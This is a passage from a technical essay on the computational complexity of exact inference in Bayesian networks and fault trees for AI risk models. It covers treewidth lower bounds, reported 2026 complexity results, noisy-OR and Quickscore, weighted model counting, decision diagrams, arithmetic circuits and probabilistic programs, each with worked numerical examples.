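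They acknowledged that their bound applies only to algorithms that accept arbitrary networks, so an algorithm might still exploit a particular arrangement of arrows. Marx's bound is broader and holds for every family of constraint graphs with growing width. His construction also uses variables with a growing number of values, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues had criticised as a poor match for models whose variables have only two or three values.

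### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written proof that refutes ETH. Both proofs consist of an algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for formulas with n variables and clauses of any fixed length as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the time eventually drops below cⁿ for every c greater than 1. Both algorithms count solutions instead of merely finding one, so the counting version of ETH is false as well.

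The 2010 theorem's stated assumption is therefore false. Its proof is still correct, but it shows only that a fast inference algorithm would refute ETH, which is already false. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also used ETH to prove a sharper version of their result, a lower bound of 2^(c√k) on planar graphs for a constant c, and that bound is no longer supported either. Their main theorem never relied on ETH and still stands, as does the #P-completeness of counting.

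None of this shows that inference on wide networks is easy. No known algorithm beats the 2010 bound, so the question is whether a different assumption can support that bound.

### Assumptions that still support a bound

The most direct replacement for ETH is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, before ETH. It states that for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). An algorithm that runs in time 2^(L^0.99) would refute SH, but one that runs in time 2^(L / log L) would not. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L, so SH is still open. Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, proved that many bounds based on ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. Their counting version, #SH, makes the same claim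 about counting solutions, and it is the safer assumption because counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

The bound follows from the reduction at the start of this section, although their paper does not discuss Bayesian networks. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network of at most n + 2m variables, and the width cannot exceed that number. An exact inference method that ran in time 2^(w^(1−ε)), times a polynomial in the size of the network, would count the formula's solutions fast enough to refute #SH. If #SH holds, the exponent must therefore grow almost in proportion to the width, although an exponent of w / log w remains possible.

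Brunner and colleagues also show that, under #SH, counting stays hard even when every clause has only two variables and no variable is negated. Such a formula is an ordinary fault tree, with two-input OR gates under one AND gate and basic events of probability 1/2. The top event can clearly happen, since it happens whenever all the basic events do, but calculating its exact probability is hard because the same basic events feed several gates.

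A different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], concerns cliques, which are groups of vertices in a graph that are all linked to one another. Trying every group of k vertices in a graph of n vertices takes time of about n^k. The assumption is that no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in time F(k) × n^c, where the exponent c does not depend on k, however fast the function F grows. ETH implies this assumption, but nobody has shown the reverse, so refuting ETH did not refute it.

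In 2001 Martin Grohe, Thomas Schwentick and Luc Segoufin used the clique assumption to prove that constraint satisfaction on a family of graphs can be solved in polynomial time only if the widths in the family stay below some limit. Their theorem carries over to Bayesian networks through the 2010 reduction. This is an inference, since Kwisthout and colleagues relied on ETH instead, but a clique problem shows why it works. Suppose a graph has k groups of n vertices each, and we want to choose one vertex from each group so that every two chosen vertices are linked. The network has one variable per group, whose n values are the possible choices, and a yes-or-no variable for each pair of groups that records whether their chosen vertices are linked. A chain of ANDs combines the yes-or-no variables. The shape of this network depends only on k, because n affects only the tables. An algorithm that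 ran in time f(G) × N^c would therefore find the clique in time F(k) × n^c, which the assumption rules out.

With ten groups of a thousand vertices, variable elimination would need a product of 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ entries, and the argument implies that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general. The argument doesn't cover networks of yes-or-no variables, which variable elimination already solves in time 2^(w+1) multiplied by the number of variables, which has the form f(G) × N^c. It also covers only networks shaped like those the reduction produces, so other families of wide networks might be easy, a gap similar to one in the 2010 theorem.

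For variables with few values, Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, collects bounds that follow from the clique assumption. One is that no algorithm can colour a graph with three colours, so that linked vertices differ, in time 2^(o(w)) times a polynomial, provided one can compute how large w must be before the exponent falls below any given fraction of w. Colouring is a constraint problem, so the 2010 reduction turns it into a network with three-valued variables and adds at most three to the width. Replacing each three-valued variable with two yes-or-no variables roughly doubles the width, so a bound of the same form holds for networks of yes-or-no variables. Apart from the computability condition, this inference gives a stronger bound than SH does, because it rules out an exponent of w / log w.

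A stronger assumption gives an even tighter bound. Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth*, point out that one strong relative of ETH has not been refuted, because it allows clauses of unlimited length. It implies a weaker hypothesis, tw-SETH, about satisfiability on formulas of a given width. Under tw-SETH, colouring a graph of width w with q colours takes at least about q^w time when q is three or more. The problem of dividing a graph into two sides with as many links as possible between them gives a similar bound for yes-or-no variables. Both problems translate into inference with almost no change in width, so variable elimination would be close to the best possible method in the worst case. But tw-SETH is itself a claim about width, which makes it less persuasive as an explanation of why width matters.

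The table gives the running times that each assumption rules out. Here ε is any positive constant, c any constant and f any computable function. The first row is a published theorem about undirected models, and the others are inferences from published reductions.

| Assumption | Models covered | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| NP-complete problems stay hard with a separate program for each input length | Yes-or-no variables, any sequence of graphs of growing width | Any polynomial in w |
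| #SH | Arbitrary networks of yes-or-no variables | 2^(w^(1−ε)) × N^c |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Arbitrary networks, any number of values | f(G) × N^c |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Arbitrary networks of yes-or-no variables | 2^(o(w)) × N^c, with the computability condition |
| tw-SETH | Arbitrary networks with at most q values per variable | (q − ε)^w × N^c |

### Why the new algorithms do not make risk models cheaper

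The algorithms that refuted ETH are closely related to exact inference. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes the core of Anthropic's method as a sum of products of tables, with one table of arbitrary numbers at each node of a graph. A safety analyst might reasonably hope to use such a method on a wide risk model.

The obstacle is the problem size at which the method becomes faster than the alternatives. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traces the constants in OpenAI's proof and compares the running time it guarantees with that of trying every setting. Majdoddin made the comparison with the best existing algorithms, then improved Anthropic's method to see how much the crossover size would fall.

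| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Size at which the proved bound starts to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limited number of clauses per variable | Trying every setting | More than 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses |
| OpenAI | One clause per variable | Best existing algorithms | About 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Anthropic | One clause per variable | Best existing algorithms | About 2^33,858 clauses, or 2^420 after improvements |
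| Anthropic | Any 3-SAT formula | Best existing algorithms | About 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) after improvements |

The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, or about 2²⁶⁶, so nobody could write down even the smallest of these formulas. A risk model with 60 variables, or even 10,000, is far smaller. Better engineering is unlikely to close the gap, because Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. A usable version would need a different kind of construction.

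One form of OpenAI's algorithm also depends on width. Dias and Lima explain the algorithm with the formula "(X1 or X2) and (X2 or X3)". The clauses share X2, so one cannot count their solutions separately. The algorithm replaces X2 in the second clause with (1 − T)X2 + T·X3, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause involves only X3, so the formula splits into two separate parts. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a count of 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope of −2 determine the line, and its value at T = 0 is the true count, 5.

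Splitting a heavily interlinked formula in this way is slow. Dias and Lima prove that this form of the algorithm takes time at least 2^(c√w), for some positive constant c, if its steps are carried out as described in OpenAI's paper. Even on an easy problem, a chain of n variables in which each clause joins two neighbours, this method needs time exponential in the cube root of n, whereas variable elimination counts the solutions in linear time. The lower bounds do not apply to two sharper versions in OpenAI's paper, which use different algebra. The only argument against using those versions on a risk model is the crossover sizes.

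### Small circuits and the permanent

An analyst who expects to query a model many times can compile it once into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. Compilation may be slow, but if the circuit is small, width no longer matters for later queries. However, a theorem of November 2026 shows, without any unproven assumption, that some models have no small circuit.

The theorem is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI and Anthropic released separate proofs on 23 November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, together with versions for the proof-checking program Lean. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) defines as

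perm(A) = sum over all permutations σ of a(1, σ(1)) × … × a(n, σ(n))

The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. A 13-by-13 matrix gives more than six billion products. Despite the resemblance, the shortcut for determinants does not work for permanents. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's paper proves that no circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

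We can infer the consequence for Bayesian networks from a short example. Suppose each of n attackers independently chooses one of n backup systems or none, and attacker i chooses system j with probability a(i, j). Harm occurs exactly when the attackers hit every system, so each must choose a different one. With two attackers, the probability of harm is a(1, 1)a(2, 2) + a(1, 2)a(2, 1). With n attackers, it is the permanent of the matrix of probabilities a(i, j).

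A small network can represent this situation with one variable for each attacker, which has n + 1 values, and one true-or-false variable for each pair of attackers, which is true if both chose a system and the systems differ. A chain of ANDs combines the pair variables. For 20 attackers, the network has about 400 variables, and no table has more than 441 rows. Suppose a circuit takes the attackers' probabilities as inputs and always returns the probability of harm. It agrees with the permanent for all small positive inputs, and two polynomials that agree on all such inputs are identical, so the circuit computes the permanent. Its size must therefore grow faster than every polynomial in n, and hence in the size of the network.

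This holds even if the compiler exploits every zero in the tables for the pairs, because only the attackers' probabilities are inputs. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that circuits without subtraction need exponentially many steps to compute the permanent, and compilers for Bayesian networks usually produce such circuits. The new theorem shows that allowing subtraction would not reduce the size to a polynomial.

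Many wide networks nevertheless have small circuits. The sixty-step attack model, for example, needs only two products. Hard networks can also be manageable at realistic sizes. With 20 attackers, plain variable elimination would need a product over all of them with 21²⁰ (about 2.8 × 10²⁶) entries. If the analyst goes through the attackers one at a time and records only which systems they have hit so far, the calculation takes about 10.5 million multiplications. With 40 attackers it takes about 22 trillion, which is slow but possible.

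VP ≠ VNP also does not settle whether P ≠ NP. An ordinary computer program can inspect the digits of a number and use them to choose its next step, which an arithmetic circuit cannot do. The theorem therefore rules out small circuits that work for all probabilities, but it does not rule out every fast program for calculating one answer.

### Hardness and the individual network

All these lower bounds describe how time grows over an infinite family of networks, so they do not determine how much computation a developer's one network needs. They also do not identify the width at which exact inference becomes impractical.

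The hardness results also assume the least favourable tables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that every sequence of graphs of growing width has some tables that make inference hard, but the tables in a real model may be easy. Their proof uses entries smaller than 2⁻ⁿ for n variables, alongside tables that force pairs of variables to agree. Experts who estimate the chance that a safeguard fails are more likely to give figures such as 0.1 or 0.02. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted a hardness result for tables with a limited range of entries but did not have one.

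For a single network, therefore, a narrow elimination order proves that exact inference is tractable, and a reviewer can check the order in seconds. A large width does not prove that exact inference is intractable, so the theorems cannot justify using an approximation in a safety case on the grounds that the risk model is too complex to solve exactly. To support that claim, the developer would have to report the width of the best order found, the queries run on the model, and which exact methods failed on it.

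## Exact methods that use structure inside the tables

If a risk model is wide, a developer can still try several exact methods before settling for an approximation. Width does not depend on the numbers in the tables, and many tables in risk models have local structure, meaning zeros, repeated values or a simple rule that generates the whole table. *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) explains that methods that use only the graph always take time exponential in the width, while methods that use local structure do so only in the worst case.

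### Breaking up a large table

The simplest way to use local structure is to redraw the graph so that ordinary elimination can exploit it. The attack model is wide because the harm H has all n steps as parents. Parent divorcing replaces H's table with a chain of intermediate variables. A2 is true if S1 and S2 both succeed, A3 is true if A2 is true and S3 succeeds, and so on up to the last variable, H. Each variable in the chain has two parents, so its table has four rows.

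The analyst can then eliminate S1, S2, A2, S3, A3 and so on. The largest groups are {C, S1, S2, A2}, {C, A2, S3, A3} and their successors along the chain, so the width is 3 instead of n for any attack of three or more steps. With 20 steps, there are 19 groups of 16 entries each, or 304 entries. The original model needed tables of over two million entries.

After two steps, the probability that C holds and both steps have succeeded is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, and the probability that C does not hold and both have succeeded is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. A third step multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, which gives 0.0729 and 0.0009. Their sum is 0.0738, the same probability of harm as before.

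A chain also works for some rules more complicated than AND. Suppose harm occurs when at least 15 of the 20 steps succeed. Each intermediate variable can then hold the number of successes so far. The width is still 3, but the intermediate variables have up to 21 values, and the groups have 12,312 entries in total.

The chain gives exactly the same answer as the original table because an analyst can work out an AND or a count one step at a time. An arbitrary table may not split up this way, so *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) treats divorcing as an approximation in general. If a variable has ten yes-or-no parents and five of them act through one yes-or-no intermediate variable with a fixed rule, its table shrinks from 1,024 rows to 64, but those five parents can then affect it only through that intermediate variable.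 Drury and colleagues advise modellers to group the parents that interact most strongly. Exact inference does not correct errors introduced by a wrong grouping.

They also describe a "simple AND" model that allows for uncertainty at the end of the chain. It has two parameters, the probability of harm when all the necessary causes are present and the probability when any is missing. If these are 0.8 and 0.001 in the three-step attack, the probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.0738 + 0.001 × 0.9262, or about 0.060. The simple AND adds one variable to the model and leaves the width at 3.

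### Noisy-OR and independent causes

Some harms have several possible causes, any one of which may be enough. The noisy-OR model describes these harms with one number per cause, the probability pᵢ that cause i produces the effect when it is present. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(no effect | causes) = product of (1 − pᵢ) over the causes that are present

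Suppose an attacker can enter a developer's network through phishing, a software flaw or an insider, and these routes, when open, succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all three are open, a noisy-OR model gives the probability of a break-in as 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496. A full table for 20 yes-or-no causes has 1,048,576 rows, while a noisy-OR model needs only 20 numbers, so experts have far fewer questions to answer. A "leaky" version adds a cause that is always present and stands for everything the modeller left out. With a leak of 0.05, the probability of a break-in rises to 0.521.

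A noisy-OR table also splits into a chain. Each cause gets its own variable that records whether it produced the effect, and a series of two-input OR gates combines these variables. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (2013) represents the chain as a sequence in time, in which the causes act one after another and the effect persists once it appears. Zhang and Poole prove a more general version for other ways of combining the causes' contributions.

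Chains do not solve the problem when many causes share many effects. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013) addresses this difficulty in a medical system that covered more than 600 diseases. The system's network has a layer of diseases above a layer of findings, such as symptoms. The diseases are independent of one another, the findings are independent given the diseases, and each finding follows a noisy-OR model. Heckerman's algorithm, Quickscore, gives exact answers for such networks without listing every combination of diseases.

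The same calculation works for hidden faults and alarms. Suppose an AI service may have any of three faults, each with probability 0.1, and each fault sets off each of two alarms with probability 0.5. An alarm is silent if every fault is either absent or fails to set it off. We can therefore multiply one factor for each fault:

One particular alarm silent: (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)³ = 0.857

Both alarms silent: (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5)³ = 0.791

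Alarms that sound take more work, because any of the faults could be responsible. Quickscore gets their probability by subtraction:

Both alarms sound: 1 − 0.857 − 0.857 + 0.791 = 0.077

To find the probability of a particular fault, the analyst repeats the calculation with that fault's probability set to 1, multiplies the result by the original 0.1 and divides by 0.077. If both alarms sound, the probability of each fault rises from 0.1 to about 0.41.

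The subtraction has one term for every subset of the sounding alarms. For n faults, m⁻ silent alarms and m⁺ sounding alarms, Heckerman gives a running time of order n × m⁻ × 2^(m⁺). The method can therefore handle hundreds of faults and thousands of silent alarms, but each additional sounding alarm doubles the work. Ten sounding alarms require 1,024 terms, and thirty require more than a billion. Heckerman considered the method practical because doctors usually observe far fewer positive findings than there are possible diseases. For a safety analyst, a quiet month is easy to analyse, but a serious incident with dozens of alarms may be infeasible.

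### When causes do not act separately

Noisy-OR assumes that learning whether one cause produced the effect gives no information about whether another cause would have produced it. Heckerman calls this causal independence. It is separate from the assumption that the causes themselves are independent, and AI risk models can easily violate both.

Noisy-OR can overestimate risk when causes are correlated. If two attack routes each succeed with probability 0.5, and both succeed exactly when the same monitoring system is down, noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 0.5. Noisy-OR can also underestimate risk when causes reinforce each other. If a malicious group has a 1 per cent chance of producing a weapon with AI assistance alone, a 1 per cent chance with a laboratory alone, and a 50 per cent chance with both, noisy-OR gives about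 2 per cent for the chance with both. It also cannot represent a safeguard as one of the causes, because adding a cause never lowers the probability of the effect.

A modeller can often repair the first example by adding the monitoring system to the network as a common cause. The two routes may well be independent once its state is fixed. Drury and colleagues instead group the causes that interact. Each group has one intermediate variable with a full table, and only the groups act independently. With six yes-or-no causes in two groups of three, this takes 8 + 8 = 16 numbers, compared with 64 for a full table and at most 12 for a model in which all six causes act separately.

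Quickscore also requires the faults to be independent, which is unrealistic if the AI system's general capability makes several of them more likely. Heckerman concedes that dependent causes are a significant challenge for his algorithm. When the dependence comes from a single common cause with a few values, the analyst can run Quickscore once for each value and average the results. This no longer works if the faults also cause one another directly.

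### Arrows that matter only sometimes

In some tables, a parent matters only when another parent has a particular value. Suppose an attacker's chance of getting help from an AI model depends on whether the model's weights have leaked, whether the developer's filter works and whether its account monitoring works. An attacker with the weights can run the model on private hardware, so the filter and the monitoring matter only if the weights have not leaked. The table therefore needs five rows instead of eight, one for a leak and four for the combinations of filter and monitoring without a leak.

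Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013) develop a general theory of such cases in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*. In their terms, the arrow from the filter is "vacuous" when the weights have leaked. The analyst can delete all vacuous arrows for a given situation and then apply the usual graph methods to what is left. They store each table as a decision tree, which makes vacuous arrows quick to find. Every independence found this way holds, but the method can miss others if the tree tests variables in an unhelpful order. Finding all of them is much harder. According to *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting* (2021), an ordinary independence can be verified in time proportional to the size of the graph, but verifying an arbitrary context-specific one is coNP-hard, so there is no fast general method unless P = NP.

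Using structure inside the tables can save a lot of computation when combined with cutset conditioning, which solves the model once for each value of a chosen variable. For example, 400 copies of an AI system might be arranged in a square, with a row for each of 20 data centres and a column for each of 20 software versions. A fault spreads along the rows if it comes from the hardware and along the columns if it comes from the software. The graph has to show both sets of arrows, so it contains a 20-by-20 grid and has a width of at least 20. Once the analyst fixes the type of fault, only the rows or only the columns remain linked, which leaves 20 separate chains of width 1. Two easy calculations, one for each type of fault, then solve the whole model.

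This example works because fixing the type of fault simplifies the model in both cases. If hardware faults spread along the rows but software faults spread in every direction, the calculation for software faults would still involve the full grid. The analyst therefore has to check the widest remaining case.

### Turning probabilities into logic

An analyst may not notice every useful regularity in a large model, so it helps to have software that searches for them. Weighted model counting does this by translating the network into a logic formula and using techniques developed for logic problems. ("Model" here means a solution of the formula, not a risk model.) Chavira and Darwiche describe the translation:

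1. Create a true-or-false variable for every value of every network variable, and another for every table entry.
2. Write clauses that give each network variable exactly one value and make an entry's variable true exactly when that entry applies.
3. Give each entry's variable a weight equal to its probability, and give everything else a weight of 1.

Each solution corresponds to one complete state of the network, and the product of its weights is the probability of that state. The probability of an observation is the sum of these products over all the solutions that agree with it. In a small example with 12 possible states, two agree with the observation and have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.018, so the observation has probability 0.02.

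The translation saves computation when a table contains zeros. Each zero becomes a short clause that forbids a combination of values, which lets the program rule out huge numbers of states at once. In the attack model, clauses of the form "if H occurs, then S1 succeeds", one for each step, replace nearly all of H's table. To calculate the probability of harm, the analyst fixes H as true. The clauses immediately force every step to succeed, which leaves only C undecided. Summing over both values of C gives the two-product formula, 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ, without any parent divorcing.

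When the clauses do not force anything further, the program picks a variable and tries both of its values. Chavira and Darwiche illustrate this with a formula of four clauses:

- A or B or C
- not A, or not B, or C
- A or D or E
- not A, or not D, or E

All four clauses contain A. If A is false, the formula reduces to "B or C" and "D or E", which share no variables and have three solutions each, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 solutions. If A is true, there are again nine, for a total of 18. The program can repeat this splitting on much larger formulas and store the results for parts that come up more than once.

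Noisy-OR tables need preparation because most of their entries are neither zero nor one. The analyst can add a variable for each pair of cause and effect that works like a biased coin: the cause produces the effect only if the coin comes up heads. All the uncertainty is then in the causes and the coins, and every other table contains only zeros and ones. *Exploiting Causal Independence Using Weighted Model Counting* (Li et al., 2008) presents more compact translations that ran up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier ones.

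Weighted model counting gives the right answer if it finishes. Its running time depends on how the clauses interact and on the order in which the program picks variables, and neither is easy to judge from the graph.

A bound that uses the number of non-zero entries is easier to calculate in advance. The method that Arun and colleagues tested gives each table a weight so that, for every variable, the weights of the tables containing it add up to at least 1. If table i has Nᵢ non-zero entries and weight xᵢ, the product of the tables has at most N₁^x₁ × N₂^x₂ × … non-zero entries, and the computer can find them in time roughly proportional to that number. Weights of one half give the earlier bound of N^1.5 for three variables with a table for each pair. In the attack model, this bound helps only once the analyst has fixed H. The full table for H has 2ⁿ non-zero entries, because every row makes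 either harm or no harm certain, but only one remains when H is fixed as true.

### A fault tree with a shared event

These methods suit fault trees because the gates in a fault tree are already logical. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023), in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, gives the example of a small aircraft that crashes if both its engines fail. Each engine fails if its own rotor fails or if the engines' shared fuel tank is empty. Two AI safeguards that rely on the same classifier would have the same structure. Let each rotor fail with probability 0.4 and the fuel run out with probability 0.3.

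Working up the tree gate by gate gives each engine a failure probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and gives a probability of 0.58² = 0.336 that both fail. The second figure is wrong because it treats the two failures as independent, although a lack of fuel stops both engines. The gate-by-gate method takes time proportional to the size of the tree, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that computing the failure probability is NP-hard once the same event can appear in several places in the tree.

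The standard remedy is a binary decision diagram, which asks about one basic event at a time and merges any branches that lead to the same remaining question. We can compile the aircraft's tree by hand:

1. Ask whether the fuel has run out. If so, the aircraft crashes.
2. If not, ask whether the left rotor has failed. If it has not, the aircraft stays up.
3. If it has, ask whether the right rotor has failed. The aircraft crashes if it has and stays up if it has not.

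The diagram has three questions, and each event appears at most once on any path. The probability of a crash is therefore

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.412

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which depends on the order of the questions. Asking about the left rotor, then the fuel, then the right rotor gives four questions instead of three, because the fuel question appears on two branches that cannot merge. The difference can be much larger in a system with 20 pairs of components that fails if both components in any pair fail. Asking about the pairs one after another gives a diagram with 40 questions, but asking about one component from every pair before turning to their partners gives about 2.1 million, even though this tree has no repeated events and is easy to solve gate by gate. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb. According to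 Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, diagrams rarely reach their worst-case size in practice.

His own method offers a firmer guarantee. It works up the tree gate by gate but keeps a symbol for any event that feeds several gates. If F is the probability that the fuel runs out, each engine fails with probability 0.4 + 0.6F. Multiplying the two engines' probabilities gives 0.16 + 0.48F + 0.36F². Running out of fuel "twice" is the same event as running out once, so F² becomes F and the result is 0.16 + 0.84F. Setting F to 0.3 gives 0.412 again. For a fixed number of shared events and gates, the running time is proportional to the size of the tree. The expressions can double in length with each additional shared item, so the method suits systems with only a few common causes.

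### Circuits for repeated questions

The formula for the crash is also an arithmetic circuit:

crash = f + (1 − f) × l × r

where f, l and r are the probabilities that the fuel runs out and that the left and right rotors fail. Once an analyst has a circuit, changing a probability means only evaluating it again. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, showed that the circuit's derivatives answer many other questions at the same time. The derivative for an event is the rate at which the answer changes as that event's probability changes.

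| Event | Probability | Derivative | Probability given a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel runs out | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Left rotor fails | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Right rotor fails | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Based on the derivatives, reducing the probability of running out of fuel lowers the risk three times as much as an equal reduction in one rotor's failure probability. For example, halving the probability of running out of fuel lowers the probability of a crash by 0.15 × 0.84 = 0.126, to 0.286. The last column can be calculated from the same derivatives. For an event with probability p and derivative D, the crash probability would be 0.412 + (1 − p) × D if the event were certain. Multiplying this by p and dividing by 0.412 gives the probability of the event after a crash. *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* (Chavira, Allen and Darwiche, 2012) notes that a computer can find the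 circuit's value and all its derivatives in time proportional to the circuit's size.

Any junction tree can be turned into a circuit, so a narrow network always has a small circuit. Amarilli, Bourhis and Senellart (2016), in *Tractable Lineages on Treelike Instances*, prove a similar result for databases whose entries are true with independent probabilities. For any fixed question in a broad class, databases of bounded width have circuits of linear size and decision diagrams of polynomial size. They also prove that, for databases of unlimited width that are easy to construct, at least one fairly simple question needs decision diagrams that grow faster than any polynomial. Other questions about the same databases may still have small diagrams.

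An analyst can often get a smaller circuit by fixing the observations before compiling. Chavira and colleagues explain why with an example from genetics. Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1, and a third variable is their sum. Observing a sum of 0 means both variables are 0. Observing a sum of 1 rules out two of the four combinations, although each variable could still be 0 or 1. Pruning the graph cannot use that information, but a logic-based compiler can. The resulting circuit works only for the chosen observations, which is enough if the analyst wants to try many probabilities for the same incident.

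They also tried this approach on random noisy-OR networks with 600 causes and 4,100 findings. A standard elimination order would have needed groups of at least 586 variables, but the compiler still handled cases with up to 29 positive findings, some in under a minute. Quickscore's running time doubles with every positive finding, whereas the compiler's depends on how the findings overlap, so it can be fast even when there are many.

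### Why a wide model can have a small circuit

Friesen and Domingos (2016) show in *The Sum-Product Theorem* that a computer can sum a circuit over all states in time proportional to the circuit's size if every multiplication in it combines parts that have no variables in common.

The proof works upwards from the inputs. Summing "this plus that" over all states gives the same result as summing each part separately and adding the results. Summing "this times that" gives the product of the two separate sums, provided the parts share no variables. The computer can therefore replace each input with its own sum and evaluate the circuit once. In the aircraft example, "left engine fails" and "right engine fails" both depend on the fuel, so working gate by gate counted the fuel twice and gave the wrong answer. The compiled formula avoids this error because it never multiplies two parts that contain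 the same event.

The theorem sets no condition on width. Friesen and Domingos show that bounded width guarantees a small circuit of this kind, but some models of unbounded width also have small circuits. One example is the square of 400 AI systems, whose graph contains a 20-by-20 grid. Its circuit adds the result for hardware faults to the result for software faults, each weighted by its probability, and both results come from short chains.

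Modellers can build this condition in from the start. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) describes a method that fits a model to data while penalising circuit size, which guarantees fast inference in the finished model even if its width is very large. A risk modeller with little data could apply the same principle by keeping a compiled circuit alongside the model and checking its size after every change. Someone who starts with a finished model has no such guarantee, because the proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 mean that some models have no small circuit that works for all probabilities, and even when one exists, a compiler may not find it.

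### Risk models written as programs

A large risk model often repeats the same component, such as one safeguard used at dozens of sites. A modeller can define that component once by writing the model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with random choices. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation*, study programs built from assignments, logical operations (AND, OR and NOT), biased coin flips, observations, and functions that other parts of the program can call. These programs can express every fault tree and every Bayesian network with yes-or-no variables.

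One of their programs contains a function for a medical test that detects 99 per cent of infections and gives a false alarm for 2 per cent of healthy people. The main program gives a patient a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection, calls the function twice, and observes one positive and one negative result. The probability of infection falls to about 1 in 20,000. The same program could model a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI system.

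Functions keep a program short but can make inference much harder. Suppose each function in a program calls the one before it twice and returns true only if both calls do. With 30 such functions, the program takes a few dozen lines but describes more than a billion coin flips. Dice, the leading exact tool, translates a program into a formula for weighted model counting. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg point out that the translation alone needs 2ⁿ variables for n such functions. Exact inference for programs with functions is PSPACE-hard in general, which is thought to be harder than NP-hard.

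Their algorithm works out what each function does once, as a table from inputs to outputs, and reuses this table for every call. For the 30 functions, it has to square a probability 30 times instead of handling a billion coins. The running time is at most of order

2^(O(k)) × d² × n³ × log³(2 / p)

where k is the largest width of any single function, d the number of binary digits wanted in the answer, n a measure of the program's size and p the probability of everything the program observes. Rare observations are therefore not a serious obstacle. For an observation with a probability of one in a billion, the logarithm to base 2 is only about 31.

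The theorem guarantees polynomial time for any program whose functions are all narrow, as long as the observations are not extraordinarily unlikely. No earlier algorithm for these programs had such a guarantee. The guarantee gives modellers a reason to split a large model into functions with few inputs and outputs, because the bound depends on the width of each function separately. But the exponent hides a constant factor, so the bound does not determine which widths are practical. The bound also does not account for zeros inside a wide function, where weighted model counting might still do better.

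## Computational experiments on width and running time

The theorems don't establish which widths are practical, so analysts must find out by running exact methods on particular networks. The results differ sharply between randomly generated networks and those built for medicine, genetics or engineering. Random networks become too wide for variable elimination while they still have few arrows. Many purpose-built networks stay narrow even with hundreds of variables, and a desktop computer has solved a nuclear accident model of more than 742 variables in 14 minutes.

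### Why random networks are wide

In *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, Gao (2012) analysed two-layer networks in which each lower-layer variable has a fixed number of parents chosen at random from the upper layer. The upper layer can represent faults and the lower layer alarms. With few alarms, the network splits into small separate pieces, each with at most one loop, and its width stays below a fixed limit however many faults there are. As the number of alarms grows, the pieces merge. Past a certain ratio of alarms to faults, the width grows in proportion to the number of faults, and the work of variable elimination grows exponentially.

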